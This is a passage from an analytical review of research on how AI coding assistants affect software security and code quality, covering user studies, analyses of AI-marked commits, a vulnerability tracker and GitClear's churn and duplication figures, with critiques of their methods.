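*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises two user studies. Asare and colleagues gave 25 students and professionals two C tasks and found that using Copilot was associated with more secure code on the harder problems but made no difference on the easier ones. Oh and colleagues gave 30 professionals either a normal tool or one deliberately corrupted to suggest insecure code. Those given the corrupted tool were more likely to write insecure code, so professionals don't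 reliably filter out insecure suggestions.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested 44 professional developers from a freelancing site. Each did one Java task with GitHub Copilot, including its chat window, and a different task without AI. The researchers varied the order and said in advance that they would grade both correctness and security. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

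One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. Everyone produced working code, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it. The other task was to let a program count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. 20 of 22 people succeeded with Copilot, and 10 of 22 succeeded without it.

No solution was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, nobody checked that the certificate belonged to the server they meant to reach. Nineteen of the 22 people without Copilot and 18 of the 22 with it allowed outdated encryption. Every solution to the Gmail task left out recommended protections against forged requests and intercepted login codes.

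Mousavi and colleagues conclude that Copilot added no security risk over unaided work. This is true per solution, but everyone failed the security grade, so it couldn't show a difference between the groups. Copilot also helped more people finish the Gmail task, which doubled the number of working but insecure programs from 10 to 20. Programs that fail to run rarely reach users, so an employer would probably notice this increase more than the unchanged failure rate.

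Overconfidence was common in both conditions, but Copilot didn't increase it overall. Participants agreed that they had solved the task securely in 31 of 44 cases with Copilot and 31 of 44 without it. They said their solution was insecure in three cases with Copilot and eight without, but the difference wasn't significant.

Only two of the 44 participants deliberately raised security in their prompts. To see what the others had missed, the researchers took 38 of the saved chats and added a prompt asking Copilot to review the code and improve its security. In one task, Copilot fixed 13 of 14 cases of outdated encryption and 42% of the missing server checks. In the Gmail task, it gave some advice on storing secrets but never mentioned the missing protections against forged requests and intercepted codes.

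Jost and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 159 developers split evenly between no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini and the paid version. Most were freelancers or worked in industry. The developers had two days to build the accounts and link lists for a small website in Python, working in their usual environment. The researchers asked all of them to pay attention to security. Two researchers gave each submission one point for each of five weaknesses it avoided, and checked their findings with two static analysers.

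Average scores among working submissions were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences favour the assistant but weren't significant: p was 0.077 for the three groups together, and 0.065 for paid Gemini against no AI after a correction for multiple comparisons. The results also varied by type of weakness:

| Share of working submissions with the weakness | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
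|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Missing input checks | 83% | 90% | 78% |

Gemini seems to have helped most with password storage and SQL injection, which programmers hear about often. It made little difference to cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. Only four participants reported doing anything to prevent this.

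Here too, people in every group overrated the security of their code. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini, although the average submission avoided only about two of the five weaknesses. Developers with more programming experience scored higher, but those who reported security experience did not.

The researchers had calculated that they needed 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect, but they compared security only among the 138 whose code worked. They acknowledge that the study could have missed a smaller effect. The comparison included 47 people without AI, 41 with free Gemini and 50 with paid Gemini. Excluding people whose code didn't work may have left the groups less alike than random assignment had made them. The researchers couldn't verify which tools participants used because the study was remote.

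### How far the 2022 results carry over

The percentages from the Stanford study are a poor estimate of results with a current assistant. Participants had to work to get C from a model that kept producing JavaScript, and much of the database result came from SQL queries built by joining strings, which current models usually avoid. Suggestions had already become somewhat safer by 2023, when a replication cited in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* found that the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%.

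Researchers still cite the finding as though it were settled. *HiLDe* (2025), which modelled its experiment on the Stanford one, says that related studies confirm it. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) treats it as evidence that developers who don't ask for security ship whatever the model produces by default. But the two trials with professionals don't support the claim that an assistant makes each piece of code less secure. In both, code written with an assistant was about as insecure as code written without one, or slightly less so.

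User behavior has changed less than the models have. Both the participants in 2022 and the professionals who used Copilot with GPT-4o rarely brought up security and often believed that insecure code was secure. Overconfidence seems to be a lasting problem, but the newer studies provide little evidence that the assistant causes it.

Neither 2026 trial used a frontier model from 2026 or a coding agent. Newer models make some mistakes less often, but a developer who hands a whole feature to an agent may also read less of the code, and these experiments can't show which effect is larger. All four main studies also graded the code exactly as participants submitted it. In a company, a colleague or a static analyser might have caught some of the flaws before the merge.

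## Defects and vulnerabilities found in committed AI code

In user studies, researchers grade code when participants submit it. To find out what reaches real software, they search public projects for code that AI tools or developers have marked as AI-generated, and check it with static analysers. Most of the problems they find are code smells rather than security flaws. It is less certain whether AI code has more problems than human code, because studies comparing the two have conflicting results.

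### Tracing an issue to an AI commit

The largest collection of marked commits comes from Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. They searched GitHub's public record of activity between January 2024 and March 2026 for signs of an AI tool in the account name, the author's name and email address, and any co-author line in the commit message. The address `noreply@anthropic.com`, for example, points to Claude. They then searched the full history of every project where they had found such a sign.

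The final dataset has 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars each. The commits were made with GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, a coding agent from Cognition. The dataset covers only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code, and excludes tests, documentation and third-party code.

A file may contain hundreds of old problems that have nothing to do with the AI commit. To separate them from new ones, Liu and colleagues compared each changed file just before and just after the commit:

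1. Run the same static analysers on both versions. ESLint and Pylint look for smells and correctness errors, and Semgrep looks for insecure patterns.
2. Match the issues that appear in both versions. If the same rule gives the same message on the same line or a nearby one, the issue is old, even if it has moved.
3. Take the unmatched issues in the new version and keep those on lines that the commit changed. These count as introduced.
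4. Count the unmatched issues in the old version as fixed.
5. Run the analysers on the project's latest version and look for each introduced issue again, using the rule and the surrounding code rather than the line number.

Suppose an agent edits the web shop's order file. It adds two lines at the top, deletes a report that used the `csv` library, and writes a refund function that ignores every error.

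| Issue | Before the commit | After the commit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL command built by joining strings | Line 12 | Line 14 | Old issue that moved |
| Refund function ignores every error | Absent | Line 31, changed | Introduced |
| Unused variable in the report | Line 25 | Absent | Fixed |
| `csv` library loaded but never used | Absent | Line 3, unchanged | Not counted |

The last row shows a gap in the method. The agent caused this issue by deleting the code that used the library, but the issue is on a line the agent didn't touch. Conversely, if the agent moves an old function to another file, the function's issues count as fixed in one file and introduced in the other.

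### What the AI commits added and removed

| Type of issue | Introduced | Share of all issues | Commits that introduced one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 (8.5%) |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 (0.5%) |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 (1.7%) |
| All | 484,366 | 100% | 27,677 (9.1%) |

The analysers flagged no new issues in about 91% of the commits. The rest added an average of 17.5 issues each.

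The most common code smell, with 41,374 cases, was catching every kind of error in the same way, which can hide failures. Among correctness issues, 82% were references to a variable or function that the analyser couldn't find. In one case, Devin passed an undefined setting called `cache` to a function in the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, so the program would crash on reaching that line. The maintainer fixed the bug 42 days later.

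One of the security issues closely resembles the order function. Copilot helped write a feature for refreshing data in Microsoft's data-formulator project. The feature's server code inserted a user-supplied table name directly into an SQL query. The code stayed in the project for several weeks before the maintainer rewrote it.

The ranking of the tools depends on the measure. Gemini had the highest share of commits with at least one issue (14.8%) and Copilot the lowest (7.5%), but Claude introduced the most issues per commit (1.95) and Devin the fewest (0.89). Liu and colleagues note that people may use the tools in different ways and settings. A tool used for large changes will also tend to have more issues per commit than one used for small repairs.

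AI commits also fixed 439,817 smells, 7,069 more than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 security issues for every one they fixed. Code that moves between files adds to both totals, which may partly explain why the two smell counts are so close. The method also favors fixes, because it counts an issue that disappears from anywhere in the file as fixed but counts a new issue only if it is on a changed line.

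Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could follow, 105,364 (22.7%) were still in their projects' latest versions. The survival rate of the code itself may differ, since someone can rewrite a line and keep its fault. Developers may not have fixed all of the other 77.3%, because an issue also counts as gone when someone deletes or completely rewrites the file.

The surviving share was almost the same for issues more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less than three months old (21.3%). This suggests that issues tend to disappear early or stay for a long time, although the older commits may come from different projects and tools. A maintainer of Stirling-PDF removed an unused variable the day after Claude added it. In another project, Devin wrote a web request without a time limit in December 2024, and it was still in the latest version. If the other server never responds, that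 program may wait forever.

Two of the researchers checked samples by hand. In all 99 commits they could verify, the markers pointed to the tool that the method had named. This check does not establish who wrote each line, since a person may have edited the code before committing it.

They also judged 99 reported issues and found that 85 were real and 14 were false alarms. The sample contained only issues that the analysers had already reported, so it can't show how many they missed. The paper's figure of 100% recall for this check therefore doesn't mean that they missed none.

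In 84 of the 99 cases, the method correctly classified whether the issue had survived. The published accuracy figures imply that it classed 45 of the 99 (45%) as surviving, twice the 22.7% rate in the full data, so the sample wasn't typical. The sample came from commits that the researchers had already checked. One possible explanation is that a few commits outside it had very many short-lived issues, which lowered the overall rate. If so, an issue from an ordinary commit is more likely to survive than the 22.7% suggests.

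Liu and colleagues did not include a human comparison group because developers often use AI without leaving a marker, so an unmarked commit may not be a person's own work. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether people doing the same tasks would introduce issues in more or fewer than 9.1% of commits, or whether more or fewer than 22.7% of their issues would remain. Earlier research cited in the paper found that smells in human-written code also stay for a long time.

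### A comparison with earlier human code

In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took their human code from before each project's first sign of AI use, to avoid counting unmarked AI code as human.

The researchers found the AI code by searching for comments in which developers say they used AI, such as "generated by ChatGPT". They adapted this approach from *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) and extended the search to 11 tools. Many matches were irrelevant. For example, a program that sends questions to ChatGPT will mention it in comments even if a person wrote every line. The researchers removed these matches with a set of rules, a language model and some manual sorting, which left 19,816 files.

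They then worked out how much code each comment referred to. A comment above a function usually describes that function, and one at the top of a file usually describes the whole file. They checked 100 functions and 100 files by hand, and the comment did mark the selected code as AI-generated for 87 of the functions and 98 of the files.

For each piece of AI code, they looked for up to two pieces of human code of similar length, in the same language and from a nearby folder in the same project. The human code had to come from a period when the project was near its final size and no longer growing or shrinking quickly. They found matches for 36,855 functions and other small units, and for 7,471 whole files.

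| Measure | AI code | Earlier human code |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per 1,000 lines | 10.04 | 13.56 |
| High-risk alerts per 1,000 lines | 0.514 | 0.52 |
| Duplicated lines | 14.29% | 27.57% |
| Duplication across files | 13.22% | 26.62% |
| Copied blocks per file | 0.504 | 0.448 |
| Days until another developer changed the code | 28.28 | 11.23 |

The alerts come from CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser. AI code triggered about a quarter fewer of them than human code. By a rough calculation, about 70% of this difference comes from two tidiness problems: values that the program never uses and code that it never runs. Together they made up 51.0% of the alerts on human code and 44.6% of those on AI code. Such leftovers build up as people edit code, and there may have been more time for them to accumulate in the human code.

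AI and human code had almost equal rates of high-risk alerts overall, but this average is little help to a team that works in one language because the difference varied by language. AI code had more of these alerts in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python. The rates were similar in TypeScript.

AI code had relatively more alerts about error handling, which fits the code smell that Liu and colleagues found most often. The ten most common alert types in AI code also included log injection, which models rarely avoided in Veracode's tests. Human code had relatively more alerts about information leaks through response times and about unreleased resources. It also contained more hardcoded passwords, keys and other secrets.

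Mao and colleagues compared 77 measures, including length, nesting and the number of branches, and found that most differences in structure were small or absent. They suggest that developers revise AI code until it fits the surrounding project. AI code contained more comments, but the researchers had selected it by looking for comments, which would by itself raise the figure.

The duplication result is surprising given GitClear's reports of rising duplication. Duplication here means identical or nearly identical blocks in more than one place. The comparison used two human samples for each AI sample, which gives more chances of finding a copy, but human code still had more duplication across files when only one human sample was kept. This doesn't prove that AI makes better use of existing code, because an agent can write a new function that does the same job as an existing one but with different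 code. The project then has two functions to maintain but no duplicated text.

The developers seem to have used AI cautiously. Commits with AI code changed fewer files and lines than the human ones, and a smaller share of them fell within the 30 days before a release (62% against 69%). The two groups differed little after seven days, but by 30 and 90 days the AI code had been changed more often, by more people and across more lines. It was also slightly more likely to be followed by a commit with a word such as "fix" or "revert" in its message, and it took longer to settle. The averages were low, so most of this extra work probably came from a small share of the commits.

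The choice of controls may explain some of the later changes. The researchers took human code only from periods when the project's size was steady, but set no such condition for AI code. People change all code more often in a busy project, so AI code from a busy period would need more follow-up whatever its quality. The AI and human code also date from different years, and a project's team size, habits and tools may have changed in between.

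The reliance on comments also limits the results because most of the comments name general-purpose chatbots, especially ChatGPT. Code that someone copied from a chat window and labelled has probably had more human attention than code an agent wrote and committed by itself. Developers who label AI code may also be more careful than those who don't. About one in eight of the sampled functions had no valid AI label, so the AI group probably includes some human code, which would make the groups look more alike than they are.

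### Commits written almost entirely by agents

Baumann and colleagues got a less favourable result from their logged agent sessions, which record whether the person or the agent wrote each line. They ran Semgrep before and after every commit and counted the new security findings in the changed files.

| Who wrote the commit | Findings introduced per 1,000 added lines | Findings fixed per 1,000 added lines |
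|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| The person and the agent | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The agent, more than 99% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Commits written almost entirely by an agent introduced nearly four times as many findings per line as commits written by people alone. Commits that people and agents wrote together had a rate close to the human one. This could reconcile the result with that of Mao and colleagues, since most of the code in their study was probably also written jointly, with a developer choosing, placing and labelling each piece.

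However, the comparison doesn't match commits by project, task or size. People may hand agents whole new web features, where insecure patterns are common, and write other kinds of code themselves.

The published rates also suggest that the sessions in which agents made their own commits added far fewer lines each than the other sessions. The rate across all commits was 0.13. If this figure pools every added line, the agents' own commits contained at most about 6% of the lines, although they came from 41% of the sessions. Very large additions often contain data or copied files, which trigger few alerts and would make the human rate look low. The fourfold difference may also not hold beyond this group of volunteers.

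### Why an alert is not an exploitable flaw

All of these studies count alerts, but whether an attacker can make use of the flagged code depends on the rest of the program.

Liu and colleagues describe a case from a project called hysteria2. Copilot wrote a line that stops a system service by passing a command to the operating system's shell, roughly like this:

```python
subprocess.run("systemctl stop hysteria-iptables.service", shell=True)
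```

Semgrep flags `shell=True` because the shell interprets special characters. If a visitor's text became part of the command, the visitor could add a command of their own. Here the command is fixed text, so visitors can't do this. The alert still has some value because a later edit might insert a variable into the command, and a developer removed the option for this reason.

A flagged line is exploitable only if an attacker can reach the program and control the line's input, and no effective check stops that input first. The most common security alert in Liu and colleagues' data, with 8,677 cases, is for file paths that the program builds from a variable. Such a path is a serious flaw if the variable holds a name that a visitor typed, and harmless if the program chose the name itself. Liu and colleagues count both kinds together, so their 85.9% precision doesn't mean that 85.9% of the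 security issues were exploitable.

Static analysers also overlook flaws, such as the missing ownership check in the repaired order function. No single line of that function is wrong, so a search for dangerous patterns would probably find nothing. The number of alerts is therefore an unreliable measure of whether a project has exploitable flaws or how serious they are.

### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI commits

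A published vulnerability is stronger evidence than an alert, because someone has found and reported a specific flaw in a product. Many of these flaws receive a number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists those that its researchers have traced to AI-written code.

The Vibe Security Radar software collects published reports of security flaws and looks for the commit that fixed each one. It then uses `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find where the faulty lines came from. If that earlier commit carries the marker of one of 40 AI tools, the software uses a language model to examine the flaw and assess whether the commit caused it. The software discards cases where the link looks unlikely.

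Between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, the tracker recorded 78 vulnerabilities linked to AI, 43 of them rated high or critical. It still showed the same total when *Vibe Coding* described it in the summer of 2026.

One of the 78 is in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. It builds a temporary file's path from a name that may be controlled by an attacker, who can then write files outside the intended folder. Participants in Perry and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when they had to keep a program inside `/safedir`. Another of the 78 is in MyTube, where a visitor who hasn't logged in can gain administrator rights by registering a passkey, a replacement for a password.

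The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports about 18 for all of the 2025 period. The rise may reflect more frequent mistakes, but developers were also committing much more AI code. Single projects can also affect the total, and OpenClaw alone accounts for about 20 of the confirmed cases.

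Dividing 78 by the 46,831 reports the tracker had scanned doesn't give AI's share of vulnerabilities, because only 24% of the reports had a known fix and the tracker can't start tracing a vulnerability without one. Many AI commits also have no marker. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the tracker, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that the confirmed cases are a lower bound and that the remaining ones weren't necessarily human-written. OpenClaw, for example, has more than 300 published reports and appears to be largely AI-written, but someone has removed most of the markers. The tracker's counts also can't be used to rank the tools. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the cases, but Georgia Tech says this is partly because they leave the clearest traces.

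Tracing a flaw to its origin can also go wrong. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) warns that tools based on `git blame` struggle to identify the commit that introduced a vulnerability, and that AI agents do better but still make mistakes. For example, if a developer repairs the order function by adding the missing ownership check, the repair only adds lines, so there is no faulty line to trace. In other cases, the last commit to touch a line may only have changed its spacing. The tracker's language model should catch some of these errors, but the tracker's developers acknowledge that the model may misjudge borderline cases.

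Attackers exploit only a small part of the vulnerabilities that researchers publish. The Decoder's *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, which draws on data from the security company VulnCheck, reports that the number of published vulnerabilities keeps climbing but is a poor guide to risk. A flaw on the tracker's list was therefore real and public, but not necessarily used in an attack.

Georgia Tech is now building models to recognise AI code from its style, which would reveal cases without markers. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, have tried this by combining several existing detectors. The combined detector correctly classified 72% of a test set split equally between AI-generated files and human-written files from 2008 to 2010. They then applied it to more than 7,000 code changes linked to published vulnerabilities, and it attributed over 75% of the introduced vulnerabilities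 to people.

That figure can't show how many vulnerabilities AI introduced. The published accuracy figures imply that the detector misclassifies about 29% of human-written files as AI code. If it has the same error rate on the vulnerable code, it would label about 29% of the vulnerabilities as AI-written even if people had written all of them, which is more than the reported share.

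## Industry reports of rising churn and duplication

GitClear, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, has published much-cited figures on churn and duplication. It tracks how developers change code across many projects, rather than looking for faults in particular pieces of AI code. Since 2022, copied lines have become much more common in its data and moved lines much rarer, while churn has risen by about half. The figures are better evidence that these changes happened than that AI caused them.

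### How GitClear sorts changed lines

In *Coding on Copilot* (2024), GitClear's first report on AI, chief executive William Harding and technical head Matthew Kloster sort every changed line into one of seven operations. The examples below come from the invented web shop.

| Operation | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added | A new line that isn't a small edit of an old one | An agent writes a refund function |
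| Deleted | A line that someone removes and doesn't restore for at least two weeks | A developer removes an old sales report |
| Updated | An existing line with about three words or fewer changed | A developer changes the database's location in one function |
| Moved | A line cut from one place and pasted unchanged into another file or function | A developer puts the order function in its own file |
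| Copied | An identical line committed to several files or functions in one commit | An agent writes the line that opens the database into four functions |
| Find/replaced | The same text replaced in three or more places | A developer renames a variable throughout the shop |
| No-op | A trivial change, such as spacing | A developer indents a block |

GitClear leaves out the no-op lines and reports the others as percentages of the remaining changes. It treats moved lines as a sign of reuse, because developers often move code into a shared file so that other parts of a program can call it.

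GitClear's copied category only covers lines repeated within a single commit. If an agent writes the same database line into twenty functions, GitClear counts the lines as copied when they are in one commit but as added when they are spread over twenty, although the resulting duplication is the same. The percentage of copied lines can therefore change when developers make larger or smaller commits. Harding and Kloster suspect that it misses a lot of copying, and suggest that the true share could be 20–25% of changes.

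Churn is a separate measure, and lines from several of these categories can count as churned. A line is churned if its author pushes it to the project's shared repository and someone reverts or substantially revises it within two weeks. The churn rate is the number of churned lines divided by the total number of changed lines.

If a developer pushes 200 lines on 1 March and rewrites ten of them on 10 March, the churn rate is 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. If the developer rewrites them on 20 March instead, the rate is zero. It is also zero if the developer corrects the ten lines before pushing, even though the finished code is the same.

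Other vendors define churn differently, so churn rates from different companies can't be compared. Hatica's *Code Churn LoC*, for example, counts only lines that the original author replaces within three weeks of the merge.

### The doubling that GitClear projected

Harding and Kloster analysed 153 million changed lines from January 2020 to December 2023. According to DevClass, about two thirds came from private companies that had agreed to share anonymised data and one third from open-source projects. The last row of this table comes from GitClear's later slides, *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI* (2025).

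| Year | Added | Deleted | Moved | Copied | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 39.2% | 19.5% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| 2021 | 39.5% | 19.0% | 24.8% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| 2022 | 41.0% | 20.2% | 20.5% | 9.4% | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 42.3% | 21.1% | 16.9% | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| 2024, projected | 43.6% | 22.1% | 13.4% | 11.6% | 7.1% |
| 2025, reported | 44.3% | 21.5% | 6.9% | 16.9% | 5.1% |

The claim that churn would double by 2024 compares 3.6% in 2021 with a projected 7.1% in 2024. Harding and Kloster made the projection by having an OpenAI model fit a curve to the earlier data. The results are almost identical to repeating the change from 2022 to 2023, so the projection depends heavily on one year's change.

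In 2025, churn was 5.1%, still well below the projected level. Some readers have mistaken the projection for a measurement. The vendor Larridin says GitClear's analysis of 211 million lines showed churn reaching 7.1% in 2025, but that analysis ended in December 2024.

The churn figures in the table come from different versions of GitClear's data, so the apparent fall between 2023 and 2025 may not be real. Churn for 2022 is 3.3% in the slides but 4.0% in the first report. The other categories for 2022 differ by at most 0.3 percentage points, so GitClear may have changed how it calculates churn. Comparing years within one version is safer. Churn rose 39% from 2022 to 2023 in the first report and 55% from 2022 to 2025 in the slides, which suggests that much of the increase came early.

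GitClear's second annual report, *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025), covers 211 million changed lines from 2020 to 2024. In 2024, copied lines outnumbered moved lines for the first time. Tech Trenches' *Why AI-Generated Code Gets Worse Over Time, Not Better* gives the report's figures as 12.3% copied and under 10% moved. New lines made up 46% of changes, according to LeadDev's *How AI generated code compounds technical debt* (2025). All three figures are further from their 2023 levels than GitClear had projected.

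Because the categories add up to 100%, a large fall in one raises the combined share of the others. The share of added lines rose between 2020 and 2023 because the share of moved lines fell. Harding and Kloster describe added code as growing in proportion to deleted, updated and moved code, but developers added about two lines for every line they deleted in both years.

The fall in moved lines also explains some of the rise in copying. The slides show the copied share rising 76% between 2022 and 2025. If moved lines are left out of the total, it rises about 50%, from 12.1% to 18.2%. That is still a large increase, but the share of added lines now falls, from 51% to 48%.

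GitClear also measures the age of the lines that developers update or delete. In 2023, 71.3% of these lines were less than two weeks old, up from 64.7% the year before. This figure is much higher than churn because it is a share of revised lines only, whereas churn is a share of all changes. Harding and Kloster projected that lines more than a month old would fall from 19.4% of revised lines in 2023 to 16.5% in 2024. Bowley writes in *Gitclear's latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact on code quality* that the share in the second report was 20%, so this projection also seems to have been wrong.

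### Fourfold, tenfold or 81% more duplication

GitClear counts duplicated blocks of five or more lines as well as copied lines. The reported increases are hard to reconcile. GitClear advertised its second report with "4x more code cloning", while LeadDev's account of the same report describes an eightfold increase during 2024, to ten times the level of two years earlier.

In 2026, GitClear conducted a much larger study with GitKraken, which sells developer software. The study covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026 and found 81% more duplication than before AI, according to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026). If duplication had risen eightfold in 2024 and was only 81% above its old level in 2026, most of the new duplication would have had to disappear in between. GitClear more likely changed the definition, the baseline or the set of projects.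 The 81% figure can't be combined with the earlier ones into a single trend.

Other evidence on duplication is also mixed. Opsera (2026), which sells software-delivery tools, reports that AI raises duplication from 10.5% to 13.5%, but Mao and colleagues found less duplication in AI code than in earlier human code.

The 2026 study found changes in other habits too:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Moved lines | Down 70% |
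| Changes to code last touched over a year ago | Down 74% |
| Calls to other functions in new commits | Down 35% |
| Code that hides errors | Up 47% |

The fall in calls to other functions is better evidence of declining reuse than the fall in moved lines, because a developer can reuse the shop's order function by calling it from a new page, without moving any code. These calls fell only half as much as moved lines, so the moved-line figure probably exaggerates the decline in reuse.

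The rise in hidden errors is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that the most common code smell in AI commits was catching every error in the same way. Harding's explanation is that writing code that never raises an error is quicker than working out which inputs a function might receive. Maintainers later have to determine which of these safeguards are needed.

Some of the trends may be levelling off. Harding told LeadDev it was "encouraging that the duplication didn't increase as much and churn only somewhat". GitClear's slides show that moved lines had already fallen by two thirds between 2022 and 2025, so a total fall of 70% by 2026 would be only slightly larger, although the baselines may differ. Harding was more worried about the neglect of old code, which was more widespread than he had expected.

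### Nine times the churn

GitClear's early reports compared one year with another, without knowing which developers used AI. For *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026), the company obtained usage data directly from GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The sample covers 2,172 developer-weeks (one developer's work in one week) at commercial companies between September and December 2025. Harding grouped the weeks by how much the developer had used AI, with a top group meant to capture roughly the heaviest 5% of users.

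| Weekly average | Non-users | Regular users | Power users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 4.3 | 22.5 | 61 |
| Diff Delta | 221 | 938 | 3,084 |
| Diff Delta in test code | 37 | 147 | 540 |
| Minutes of colleagues' review time | 133 | 416 | 482 |
| Churned lines | 9 | 87 | 173 |

Diff Delta is GitClear's score for lasting, substantial changes to code. It ignores moved lines and trivial edits and discounts churned code. Regular AI users scored about four times as high as non-users and had 9.4 times as many churned lines.

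The report's abstract says that AI users "churn code at a 9x higher rate", but the underlying figure of 9.4 compares churned lines per week, not the share of each user's code that churns. For example, if Ana writes 1,000 lines in a month and 50 churn within two weeks, while Ben writes 5,000 and 450 churn, Ben churns nine times as many lines but less than twice the share of his code (9% against 5%).

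| | Ana | Ben | Ben compared with Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines written | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 times |
| Churned lines | 50 | 450 | 9 times |
| Durable lines | 950 | 4,550 | 4.8 times |
| Churn rate | 5% | 9% | 1.8 times |

Ben has nine times as many churned lines as Ana, but 91% of his code lasts at least two weeks. If his churn rate were nine times hers, he would lose 45% of his code, or 2,250 lines. If both had a churn rate of 5%, Ben would still have five times as many churned lines as Ana because he writes five times as much code.

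Later in the report, Harding makes a similar adjustment by dividing the 9.4 by regular users' advantage in output, which he puts at 4.2. He concludes that churn grew 2.2 times as much as output. This figure describes the problem better than the ninefold one, though it isn't a true churn rate either, because output here mixes scores and counts.

Power users had about 19 times as many churned lines as non-users and 14 times the Diff Delta, so they churned only about 1.4 times as much relative to their output. This is unexpected because, if AI use by itself caused churn, the heaviest users should do worst on this measure. The group was small, though, and Harding treats its results with caution.

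Commit frequency also explains some of the gap, because developers who push only finished work leave no record of their earlier revisions. According to GitClear's *Shareable Code Research*, the company identifies churned code partly to even out the difference between people who commit 100 times a day and people who commit once. Regular AI users committed about five times as often as non-users. Per commit, they churned 3.9 lines, compared with 2.1 for non-users and 2.8 for power users.

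### How GitClear accounts for other explanations

Harding doesn't claim that AI made regular users four times as productive. He gives three other explanations for most of the gap:

- **Seniority.** Senior engineers may adopt AI early, and they also tend to work on more of a project and push code with less review. Regular AI users made almost three times as many commits as a typical contributor.
- **Type of company.** Startups have fewer rules about tools and less old code to deal with. The median startup developer in GitClear's data produces 89% more durable code than the median developer at a large company.
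- **Busy weeks.** Developers may turn to AI more when they are building something new or have few meetings. The amount of work would then explain the AI use, and not the other way round.

The first explanation is a guess based on behaviour. GitKraken's *The AI Multiplier Effect*, which presents the same research, acknowledges that nobody measured the developers' experience.

To better isolate AI's effect, Harding compared each developer's output with their output in the same week a year earlier. Regular users produced about 25% more than they had in 2024, a much smaller difference than the fourfold gap found when comparing different developers. GitKraken gives the increase as 3% for non-users, 12% for light users and 85% for the small group of power users.

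The 25% could still be too high, because developers may use AI most in their busiest weeks. Grouping weeks by AI use would then compare busy weeks in 2025 with ordinary weeks in 2024. The figure could also be too low, because some of these developers probably already used AI in 2024.

The report doesn't compare developers' churn with their own past churn. Senior engineers, startups and busy weeks could all raise churn as well as output, so the ninefold difference might shrink just as much under that comparison. The finding shows that heavy AI users churn more code, but not how much of that churn is due to AI.

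### Whether churn means poor code

It is reasonable to treat churn as a warning, because it means someone pushed code and then had to redo part of it. Harding and Kloster describe churned lines as changes that were "either incomplete or erroneous" when their author pushed them, and argue that more churn means a greater risk of mistakes reaching users.

Research from before AI assistants supports a link between churn and defects. Omen's *Git Churn Analysis* cites Nagappan and Ball's Microsoft study of Windows Server 2003, which found that relative measures of churn, such as churned lines divided by total lines, predicted how many defects the system had. This supports using rates over raw counts. But the study looked at how much and how often code changed, not how soon someone revised a new line.

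Churn can also mislead. If nobody notices that the web shop's order function is open to SQL injection, the function stays unchanged and adds nothing to churn. If a colleague spots the flaw the next day and replaces the query with a parameterised one, the shop becomes safer but its churn rises. A team that reviews AI code carefully could have more churn than a team that never reviews it.

Harding takes a milder view of churn in his later report than in his first. He cites research that traces churn to several causes, including changes in what the customer wants, and writes that churn is far from an "unalloyed signal of bad code". He also suggests that senior developers produce heavy churn as they rewrite an assistant's rough draft into good code before review. If so, much of the churn happens before a merge, and the discarded lines never reach users.

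Working faster can also raise churn because the two-week limit is fixed. Suppose a team used to write a feature and adapt its code three weeks later for the next feature. If AI lets the team start the next feature after one week, the same revision now counts as churn, even though the number of revisions per line hasn't changed.

Churn is therefore most useful as a reason for a team to check whether its churned lines were bug fixes, responses to review or abandoned experiments. GitClear's published totals don't separate these. Harding lists the relation between churn and defects among the questions for future research.

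### Whether AI caused the trends

In their first report, Harding and Kloster did not measure which lines AI wrote. They assumed that Copilot's prevalence was 0% in 2021, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023, and found a correlation of 0.98 between these figures and churn. With only one value a year, anything that grew slowly in 2022 and quickly in 2023 would produce a similar correlation, even if it had nothing to do with churn.

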